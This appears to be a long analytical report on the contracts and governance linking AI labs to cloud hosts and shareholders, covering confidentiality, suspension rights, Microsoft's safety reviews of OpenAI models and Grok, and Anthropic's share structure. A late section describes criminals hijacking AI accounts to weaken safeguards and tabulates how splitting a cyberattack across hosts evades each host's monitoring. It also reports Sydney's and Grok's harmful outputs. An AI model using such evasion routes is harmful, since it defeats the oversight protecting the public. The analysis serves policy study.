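The redacted passages could contain more than prices. SEC rules allow a company to redact part of an exhibit only if the information is immaterial to investors and the company treats it as private or confidential. After the events of June, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that a clause about reporting its models to the government was immaterial. It is therefore less likely, though still possible, that the redactions in the financing agreements cover such a clause. This reasoning does not apply to the hosting contracts, which Anthropic did not file.

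Anthropic may have left these contracts out because SEC rules do not usually require a company to file contracts it makes in the ordinary course of business. One exception is a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent". Anthropic describes its computing capacity as a "single, fungible pool" from several partners, which would support an argument that it does not depend on any one of them. That argument is harder to accept for a host that supplies capacity worth billions of dollars a year and also sells Claude.

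The investors' rights agreement probably matters less now that Anthropic is a listed company. Under the model agreement published by the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, investors lose their rights to receive regular accounts and inspect the company when it goes public. If Anthropic's agreement follows this template, its partners must now rely, as shareholders, on the same public reports as everyone else. The template also requires investors to keep what they learn from the company confidential unless the law requires disclosure.

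### How a confidentiality clause treats a voluntary warning

A typical confidentiality clause defines the information it protects, often as anything a reasonable person would understand to be secret. The recipient may use the information only for the purposes of the agreement and share it only with employees and advisers who need it. The clause usually excludes information that is already public, that the recipient already knew or lawfully obtained elsewhere, or that the recipient developed independently.

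Most clauses also allow disclosure that the law compels, for example through a court order, a subpoena or a formal demand from a regulator. The recipient normally has to warn the other party first, if the law permits, so that the other party can object. The recipient may then disclose only what the demand covers.

A chief executive who decides to call an official is not compelled to do so. The same is true of one who agrees to an official's informal suggestion to tell a colleague, which is how sources familiar with Amazon described Jassy's contact with Bessent. Some contracts are broader and permit disclosure that a government authority "requests". Such a clause might have covered Jassy's second conversation, but it would not have covered his first, unprompted remark.

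Whether the information was confidential in the first place depends on how Amazon got it:

- Fable 5 was on public sale, so Amazon could argue that its own tests of the model were independent work. That argument would fail if its contract with Anthropic treated test results as confidential.
- The researchers also tested Mythos, which only selected organizations could use. Anthropic probably attached stricter conditions to that access, so the Mythos results would have been riskier to share.
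- Prompts that Amazon stores from Bedrock belong to its customers. As it stood in 2025, AWS's standard customer agreement promised not to disclose customers' content to a government except to comply with the law or a binding order. The special terms for Fable may differ, but sending officials a customer's suspicious prompts could break a promise to that customer even if Anthropic had no objection.

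A company that reports a danger has little legal protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers only individuals, and a lab does not normally break the law because someone has found a jailbreak. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against a company that had warned of a grave danger, but a partner's lawyers could not rely on that in advance, especially when the danger might turn out to be small.

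If Amazon had breached a confidentiality clause, Anthropic would find it hard to prove how much money a phone call had cost it, and an injunction would come too late. But Anthropic can leave its Amazon contract if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to cure it, and Amazon could not undo a warning to an official. If the hosting contract contained a confidentiality clause that covered the finding, Anthropic might therefore have had an argument for escaping a commitment of at least $110 billion. It probably had little wish to test that argument, since it needs Amazon's chips and did not publicly accuse Amazon of breaking an agreement.

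A partner could avoid most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence to the contract that allows either company to report a serious safety finding confidentially to a named government office, after telling the other company and waiting for a fixed period. Without that sentence, under the usual clause, Anthropic gets more warning when a court demands information than when a partner volunteers it.

### When a host may suspend a customer

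A host that is worried about a model may be able to stop serving it without telling outsiders. The three large hosts publish standard terms for stopping service, and in 2025 these differed mainly in whose safety could justify it.

AWS's customer agreement was the broadest. It let AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice if AWS determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to its services "or any third party". A model that helped criminals break into hospitals would arguably pose such a risk, even if AWS's own systems were safe. AWS could also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

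Google Cloud's terms focused on protecting Google and its customers. Google could suspend a service immediately if it reasonably believed this was necessary to protect its services, its infrastructure or other customers, or to comply with the law. For other breaches of its acceptable use policy, Google would first ask the customer to fix the problem and could suspend the service if the customer did not fix it within 24 hours. Microsoft's customer agreement allowed suspension during a material breach, with advance notice when reasonable.

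These terms were written for ordinary customers. A company that commits $110 billion negotiates its own contract, and Anthropic would have had good reason to limit a host's power to cut off its service. The standard terms are still a guide to what the hosts ask for when they have the stronger position.

Under the standard AWS terms, Amazon would have been freer to stop serving a customer at an official's request than it would be to volunteer information to that official under a typical confidentiality clause. Cutting off a lab's computing power can interrupt training and harm customers who use the lab's other models, so it seems justified only when a model is causing harm or is about to. Removing one model from the host's own marketplace does much less damage, and customers can often buy the model elsewhere, so removal could be a sensible precaution during an investigation.

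### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX has a much simpler way to stop supplying Anthropic. In May 2026, the two companies announced that Anthropic would rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. At the end of that month, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could then end on 90 days' notice. He said the short term was "our request, not Anthropic’s".

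SpaceX was itself preparing to list its shares, and the SEC's staff asked whether it had considered filing the contracts. In its reply of 1 June, SpaceX argued that its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic, because either side could end the contracts on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). It therefore did not file them.

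The agreements have grown since then, as the two companies' filings show:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Length | Until May 2029 | Into 2029 |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
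| Notice | 90 days | 90 days |

The earliest dates on which Anthropic could lose the capacity are therefore early April and the end of May 2027. In Cape Fear Advisors (2026), *Anthropic, Amended*, SpaceX is the only named supplier whose contract either side can end in this way. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that sum after September 2027. Losing SpaceX's capacity would probably hurt Anthropic, because some of the capacity that might replace it could arrive late or not at all. However, SpaceX's capacity seems expensive, and Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would give it up first.

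SpaceX could also use the notice period to bargain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), reported Musk's reply that both sides bear risk, since SpaceX would earn less if computing power became cheap. That is a fair answer about price, but a safety dispute would still be hard to judge because neither side has to give a reason for leaving. Outsiders might not know whether SpaceX was worried about a model, wanted more money or needed the chips for its own model, Grok.

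### Musk's condition about harm to humanity

In posts on X in May, quoted by Willison, Musk wrote that SpaceX could withdraw its computing power if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". He also said that he had spent time with senior people at Anthropic and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity.

The condition is known only from Musk's statement. Fortune (2026) called it "the kill-switch clause", but there is no public evidence that it is a clause. It was missing from the press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. SpaceX did not file the agreements. The cancellation terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's prospectus consist of the initial periods and the 90 days' notice, and do not mention harm. An unpublished contract could still contain the condition.

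The difference is important for now because SpaceX would need a specific right in the contract to reclaim the capacity before the initial periods end. After that, it can leave for any reason, so a safety clause would only let it act in less than 90 days. That could matter in an emergency, since 90 days would be far too slow to stop an attack already under way.

Willison assumed that Musk would decide for himself what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. The wording allows this, because Musk did not specify a test, what evidence SpaceX would have to produce or who would hear Anthropic's side. He also runs a competing lab. A safety condition in a hosting contract would be more credible if it referred to an agreed severity scale and had an independent evaluator judge the model against it. Even then, a host could take back its chips without telling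 a government or other hosts what was wrong, and Anthropic could move the same model to another cloud.

### What competition authorities found

Regulators had read some of the earlier contracts before Anthropic published anything. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to demand documents about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, came out in January 2025.

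The staff found that the cloud companies acquired significant rights to equity and, in some cases, a share of the lab's revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted, or a degree of control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The cloud companies could also receive sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others.

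The FTC staff treated this flow of information as a competition problem, since a cloud company might use it to improve its own models. The same information could also help safety, because a host that knows more about a model is more likely to notice a danger. But a lab will share less if it thinks the host might use the information against it, which makes confidentiality clauses more important to the lab. The report is good evidence that earlier agreements included such rights, but it can't show which of them survive, because Anthropic signed its current contracts with the three large hosts later, between November 2025 and April 2026.

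The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked the narrower question of whether either partnership with Anthropic counted as a merger it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's did not, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not meet the alternative test based on their share of supply. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic. In November 2024 it cleared Google's partnership because it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, meaning the ability to shape its commercial policy.

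The Amazon decision would be harder to reach on the same grounds today. The turnover threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic earned $16.3 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026 and has very probably passed it. The CMA would then have to consider influence. Under its guidance, it may examine any shareholding of 15% or more, and looks at smaller ones only exceptionally. Google's cap of 14.99% is just below that level, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Amazon's cap is lower.

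Staying below the threshold helps the investors avoid merger reviews and helps Anthropic remain independent, but it also deprives the investors of most of the formal power they might have used to make Anthropic deal with a dangerous model. The CMA can also consider other sources of influence, including commercial dependence. A host that supplies chips and sells Claude has plenty of this kind of influence, but it comes from contracts the public cannot read.

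## Microsoft's checks on OpenAI's models and on Grok

A cloud provider can test a model before its customers get it, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI's models and with Grok, the family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review new OpenAI models. The board gave Microsoft an early look at them, but it worked only if both companies followed the procedure, and Microsoft didn't always do so. For Grok, Microsoft relied on its own testers and decided alone when to put the model on sale.

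### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to Microsoft's (2023) paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as the Bing search engine.

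For each review, staff documented in detail how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Where appropriate, this work included adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and evaluations by outsiders. Each review was also meant to identify what the model could do. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft then ran a second review of the finished product, without OpenAI. A product can behave differently from the model inside it because the developer adds filters and instructions. In Bing's chatbot, for example, Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in a session to keep conversations from drifting.

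Microsoft's paper leaves out the board's members, the thresholds, and what happened when the two companies disagreed, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft had a veto. Microsoft could have blocked a release if both companies had to consent, but under majority voting its power to do so would have depended on which company held more seats.

People at OpenAI evidently thought that releases needed the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts a meeting of OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022. Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The two it had not approved were letting users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and deploying it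 as a personal assistant.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft gave Bing users in India a version of GPT-4 that the safety board had not yet evaluated. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about this in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that the lapse mattered because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

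OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account, in which an employee took director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

The public found out much more slowly. In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had run into the chatbot's problems months earlier. In Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft explained that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". The first tests may well have used earlier models, but the explanation did not mention that a later test had used GPT-4.

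Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the safety board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, but the company later confirmed it. The allegation therefore took at least 18 months to become public, and it came from a former employee, without an announcement from either company.

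Microsoft skipped the joint board's check, although people usually think of such a board as a way for the host to check the lab. OpenAI seems to have been the more cautious of the two about Bing. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. Microsoft had reason to hurry because it was trying to win users from Google.

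The test did little known harm, and trying a system on a small group of real users can be a good way to find its faults. Users in India reported strange behaviour, but Microsoft still launched a chatbot with similar faults in February. Kokotajlo said that the safety board, once it knew of the test, did nothing to stop the wider launch. Neither company has announced any penalty for the lapse or any rule about who should have been told. The simplest such rule would have required the safety board to tell both companies' directors whenever someone deployed a model without its approval.

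### The board today

It is unclear whether the joint Deployment Safety Board still meets or has been replaced by Microsoft's internal review. Microsoft's more recent publications describe the review of releases as the company's own process. In a blog post, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft said that its pre-deployment review and red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker) had covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. The fuller *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) explains that product teams take their plans to Microsoft's in-house experts before release.

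Microsoft's in-house process handled more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500, or about ten every working day, between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Most were presumably new features and products rather than new frontier models, so the total is weak evidence of how thoroughly Microsoft examines a new OpenAI model. It also doesn't show how many releases Microsoft delayed or refused.

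Microsoft now has formal agreements with two government testers, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the UK. Their experts can examine how Microsoft's "AI models and systems" respond to misuse and to attempts to get past safeguards. A Microsoft product that runs on an OpenAI model is arguably one of those systems, so officials could learn of a flaw in the OpenAI model through these tests. It is less clear that they could learn of a flaw in a model that Microsoft only resells.

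### Microsoft and the firing of Sam Altman

The safety board did not keep Microsoft informed about OpenAI's leadership. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company but had no seat on its board of directors. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments beforehand. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that he "couldn't get anything out of anybody".

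Nadella and other executives, including the chief technology officer Kevin Scott, discussed on a video call whether a dispute over speed and safety had led to Altman's firing. Microsoft had been reviewing OpenAI's models for about two years, but its executives still couldn't tell whether the directors had acted on a safety concern. The directors had come to distrust Altman partly because of what he had told them about safety approvals, but their public statement accused him only of not being "consistently candid".

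Microsoft had no formal say in what happened next, but it had considerable influence. It announced that it would set up a new operation for Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer made that threat credible. Altman and Nadella also exchanged messages about a joint statement and about who should sit on a new board. Altman was back in his job less than five days after losing it.

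Campbell told the jury in 2026 that she had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to put safety first. Although she may have been wrong about Microsoft, a partner's commercial power can work against people inside a lab who raise a concern, even if the partner doesn't know about it. The directors bear some responsibility for this, because they gave Microsoft no safety reason to consider.

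### The observer seat

After Altman's return, OpenAI let Microsoft send a non-voting observer to its board meetings. An observer normally hears the discussion and reads the confidential papers. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, after about eight months, saying that OpenAI's new board had made enough progress for the seat to be unnecessary. Cairn Wiki attributes the decision to regulatory pressure, which probably played some part, since competition authorities in the US, the UK and the EU were looking at the partnership at the time.

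A Microsoft observer could have been useful for safety. An observer present in December 2022 would have heard Altman tell the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Microsoft helped run the joint board and could have checked whether that was true. The directors would also have been more likely to learn of the India test, though the observer would have had some reason not to mention it.

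Competition law discouraged Microsoft from observing OpenAI's board meetings, just as it discouraged Google and Amazon from close involvement in Anthropic, where their ownership is capped. A rival that attends a lab's board meetings may learn the lab's commercial plans as well as its safety problems. Limiting the observer to safety discussions would reduce that risk, but Microsoft and OpenAI announced no such arrangement when Microsoft's observer seat ended.

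### The expert panel on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft long contained a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work at least as well as people. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the newest technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

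Under the terms Willison quotes, Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Cairn Wiki puts Microsoft's stake after the deal at about 27%, worth $135 billion, and says OpenAI made a further commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

The panel's job was to settle a commercial question rather than assess safety. It would have had no reason to examine a model that was dangerously good at hacking but well short of AGI. The published terms also gave it no power to delay a release. When OpenAI restructured the same month, it separately agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can order it to reduce a risk or halt a release. Microsoft does not control that committee.

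Under the agreement, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 and includes systems developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. The guardrails could limit what Microsoft may do with a very powerful model, but the companies have not publicly explained what they are or who would decide whether Microsoft had followed them.

### The 2026 amendment

On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement again. Under the new terms, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI condition is gone. The expert panel therefore seems to have little or nothing left to decide.

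The amendment probably made Microsoft a weaker check on OpenAI. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now serve its products through any cloud. OpenAI says in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that its products will still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". If Microsoft refused to sell a model because its testers had found something alarming, OpenAI could offer the same model through Amazon, which has said it plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's refusal would still protect its own customers, but it could no longer do much to keep the model from customers of other clouds.

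The table sets out what each arrangement gave Microsoft in matters of safety.

| Arrangement | Power over safety | Duty over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, from 2021 | A part in reviewing models above the thresholds, possibly with a veto | To submit its own deployments for review, with no known penalty for failing to |
| Leadership crisis, November 2023 | Informal influence only | None |
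| Observer seat, until July 2024 | A chance to hear about problems and raise them, without a vote | None known |
| Agreement of October 2025 | None over releases | Unspecified guardrails on its use of models developed after AGI |
| Amendment of April 2026 | It may be able to decline a model, which OpenAI can then sell elsewhere | None known |

These published arrangements neither require Microsoft to tell a government about a dangerous OpenAI model nor expressly forbid it from doing so. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and receives part of its revenue, so it would lose money if officials took such a model off the market.

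### Microsoft's tests of Grok 4

Microsoft had no joint board with xAI. It began selling Grok 3 on its cloud platform, then called Azure AI Foundry, in May 2025. That July, it was preparing to add Grok 4 when the Grok chatbot posted messages on X praising Hitler. Musk introduced Grok 4 a few days later.

The posts set off "alarm bells" inside Microsoft, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, a report by The Verge. Microsoft's red team tested Grok 4 throughout July, and one source described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft usually offers new OpenAI models on the day they come out, but it held Grok 4 back and prepared a private preview for selected customers.

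Grok 4 went on general sale in September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says that Microsoft and xAI had spent the past month improving the model's "responsible design", and that Microsoft had safety-tested it. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports that customers worldwide could use the faster versions released with Grok 4, seemingly without restrictions.

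Microsoft's testing therefore appears to have delayed Grok 4 by about two months and led to some changes. It is unclear how much safer the model became, because the phrase "very ugly" comes from one anonymous person and refers only to early reports, and Microsoft's announcement gave no before-and-after results. xAI may have retrained the model, or Microsoft may have relied mostly on filters around it. Microsoft used such filters when it began hosting Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023, switching on its own content safety system by default to catch harmful prompts and answers.

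This kind of check has a clear advantage over a joint board, because Microsoft could keep Grok 4 off its own platform without anyone's agreement or an official's help. The restriction was also much milder than the worldwide shutdown that followed Amazon's warning about Fable 5, since a private preview let some customers try Grok 4 while the work continued.

But Microsoft's red team was still testing Grok 4 after xAI had released it, so the delay protected only Azure customers. Microsoft could examine OpenAI's models before their public release, at least when the companies followed the procedure. Other hosts of Grok had no obvious way to learn what Microsoft had found. Hateful posts are probably not a national-security matter, so Microsoft had little reason to tell the government in this case. But if the red team had found that Grok 4 gave good instructions for making a chemical weapon, quietly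 delaying the model on Azure would have been a poor response.

### The later Grok scandals

Grok continued to produce harmful content after Microsoft put it on general sale. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) lists racist messages, nonconsensual sexual images of adults, and explicit images of children. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft retested Grok, restricted it or asked xAI for changes in response.

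Microsoft may have had less to fix than the headlines suggest, because the notorious images came from the consumer chatbot, which had image tools and a connection to X that a business using a Grok model on Azure might not have had. Still, the scandals were evidence of how carefully xAI trained and supervised its models, the same kind of evidence that had prompted Microsoft's caution in July 2025. A host that delays a model after one scandal should be able to say what would lead it to review the model again after another. Microsoft would also have had a legal duty to report any apparent images of child abuse that it learned of on its own service.

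Being a defendant in Musk's lawsuit made it awkward for Microsoft to comment publicly. Axios noted at the end of April 2026 that Grok's record had not yet come up at the trial. It suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be saving the subject for later, or avoiding it because the law on chatbot behaviour is unclear. Microsoft perhaps had another reason to avoid it, since a lawyer could have asked why it had chosen to sell Grok.

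### Why Microsoft kept its staff off Fable 5

In June 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed over the records Anthropic keeps to catch misuse. On 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out, Warren reported in *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the new retention rules. Reuters added that the concerns were about customer data and confidential information.

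Anthropic could keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, beyond the 30-day minimum for all prompts and answers, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*. An engineer who pasted a customer's code into Fable might leave a copy in Anthropic's records long after finishing the work. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* says that Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives, and that other partners' models remained available.

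At the same time, Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to all Foundry customers, recommending it for agents that reason over an organization's data, and using it in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. This can be reconciled with the decision by Microsoft's lawyers, because each Foundry customer could decide for itself whether to accept the retention terms, while Microsoft's employees handle information that belongs to other companies. A law firm might reasonably have made the same decision.

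The restriction was not a judgement that Fable 5 was unsafe, and nothing connects it to Amazon's warning the next day. The export order superseded it within two days.

The dispute does point to a real drawback of monitoring. Companies with a lot of confidential data have the most reason to object to it, and they are often the largest customers. A lab or host can exempt customers it trusts, as Amazon does for some users of Fable, and this is probably fairly safe as long as the customer controls its own account. But criminals sometimes steal accounts, and an unmonitored one would be especially valuable to them.

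### Who watches for misuse

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit dealt with such a theft when it found that an international group had collected customers' login details from public websites and used them to get into generative AI services. The group altered what the services could do, then sold access to others along with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off the group's access, strengthened its safeguards and sued. A complaint unsealed in Virginia in January 2025 made the case public, and Microsoft named four of the main developers the following month. A court order also let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on.

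A host is well placed to catch this kind of crime because it manages the accounts and can see when someone uses them oddly. A lab that receives no records from the host, like OpenAI on Foundry, can't see this. Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry itself, so how the host and the lab divide the work depends on which model the criminal chooses.

Microsoft also gives approved Azure OpenAI customers full control over its content filters. A security company testing malicious code, for example, might have a good reason to want this control. Microsoft knows which customers have it, but a researcher at OpenAI who saw only the model's public behaviour would not know how many people were using the model with weaker filters.

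The table below applies the arrangements on Foundry and Bedrock to a person who wants help with a cyberattack. It is an inference from the companies' published terms, which allow exceptions.

| What the person does | Who can see it | Who probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an OpenAI model on Foundry for several weeks | Microsoft, if its filters flag the prompts | OpenAI |
| Uses Claude on Foundry for several weeks | Anthropic | Microsoft, apart from account and billing records |
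| Uses Fable on Bedrock for several weeks | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Divides the work between Claude and an OpenAI model on Foundry | Anthropic and Microsoft each see a part | Either company, for the whole |
| Divides the work between Fable on Bedrock and Fable bought directly from Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic each see a part | Either company, for the whole |

The last two cases are the most worrying, because each half of the work might look harmless on its own. Someone could ask one model to find flaws in a program and ask another to "test" them. Microsoft warned in its 2025 report that attackers often exploit differences between the safety systems of different AI products.

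When Microsoft confirms an issue in one of its AI services, it opens "companion cases" to check its other services that use similar models, which is a sensible answer to part of this problem. No published rule requires a host to do the same for the lab, or for a competing host that sells the same model. A host could often describe the attack technique without revealing any customer's prompts, and members of the Frontier Model Forum can already use its private channel for this. Sharing the customer's name would do more to stop a particular attacker, but it might breach the host's promises to that customer.

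The division also affects what the government learns. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the Commerce Department, but it can report only what it sees. Even if Anthropic keeps its promise, the department would miss an attack planned entirely on Bedrock unless Amazon reported what it found there to Anthropic or directly to officials. Microsoft has called for licensing rules that would give regulators regular information about frontier models, but for now OpenAI also cannot see malicious activity on Foundry unless Microsoft reports it.

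## What Anthropic's shareholders owe and can do about safety

If a company only owns shares in a lab, its duties and its influence over safety depend on the law and on the votes and bargaining power that come with the shares. Anthropic's November 2026 stock offering brought in many new shareholders but gave them almost no say in how the company is run.

### Which shareholders have duties

Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a shareholder without control may generally vote, sell or do nothing in its own interest. It owes no duty to the company or the public merely because it owns shares, and it is not liable for harm the company does. Directors must act with care and put the company's interests ahead of their own. A controlling shareholder also has a duty of loyalty, which matters mostly when it does business with the company it controls.

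A Delaware statute has defined control since March 2025. A shareholder controls a company if it holds a majority of the votes, has the right to choose a majority of the board, or holds at least a third of the votes and has enough managerial authority to have the same effect. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock, so neither is close to meeting this definition, even though Anthropic depends on their chips.

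Controlling shareholders and directors owe these duties only to the company and its shareholders, so a hospital that lost its records to an attacker using Fable could not sue for a breach of them. Large funds have tried to widen the duties, because they own shares in thousands of companies and an AI disaster could cost them more on their other holdings than they would make on one lab. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in court that directors had to consider losses to shareholders' other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed his case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company.

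### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets a board pursue all three at once.

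Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so about 24,100 Anthropic shares would have been enough at the offer price of $83. The rule appears to count shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could sue. But they would probably lose, because the law protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Such lawsuits have been very rare.

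The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. Experts quoted in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders. It created the trust to fill that gap.

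### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table follows the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
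| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Outside holders can vote on the directors whom the trust does not choose, and on other matters put to all shareholders. But the founders can outvote all the outside holders combined, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter change that would damage that class's rights. Such a class vote is probably the only kind that outside holders could win, and the only kind that Amazon and Google are likely to get.

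The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It could in principle choose directors who would withdraw a dangerous model against the founders' wishes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

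Investors used to have more power over this arrangement. In the trust's 2023 design, a supermajority of shareholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article called "a kind of failsafe". *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written six weeks before the listing, reports that investors with voting preferred stock also elected one of the seven directors. The prospectus cover mentions no such seat, so it probably disappeared when the company went public. The agreement governing the trust was still private in October, so it is hard to tell how much of the 2023 failsafe survives.

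Under Delaware's definition, the founders' company looks like a controlling shareholder because it has a majority of the general vote, and so does the trust because it can choose a majority of the board. The only shareholders with duties to Anthropic are therefore its founders and the trust it created, not its partners.

### What Anthropic told investors about the risks

Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement, so a company has good reason to mention every danger it can think of, but it also wants to sell shares. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had dealt with this tension by trying to sound like a normal company. It mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, treats most problems of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as ordinary engineering, and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety.

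He also found that Anthropic's main business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who wanted Anthropic to slow down for safety would therefore be asking it to risk what it presents as its main advantage. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended filing of early November added text about AI safety.

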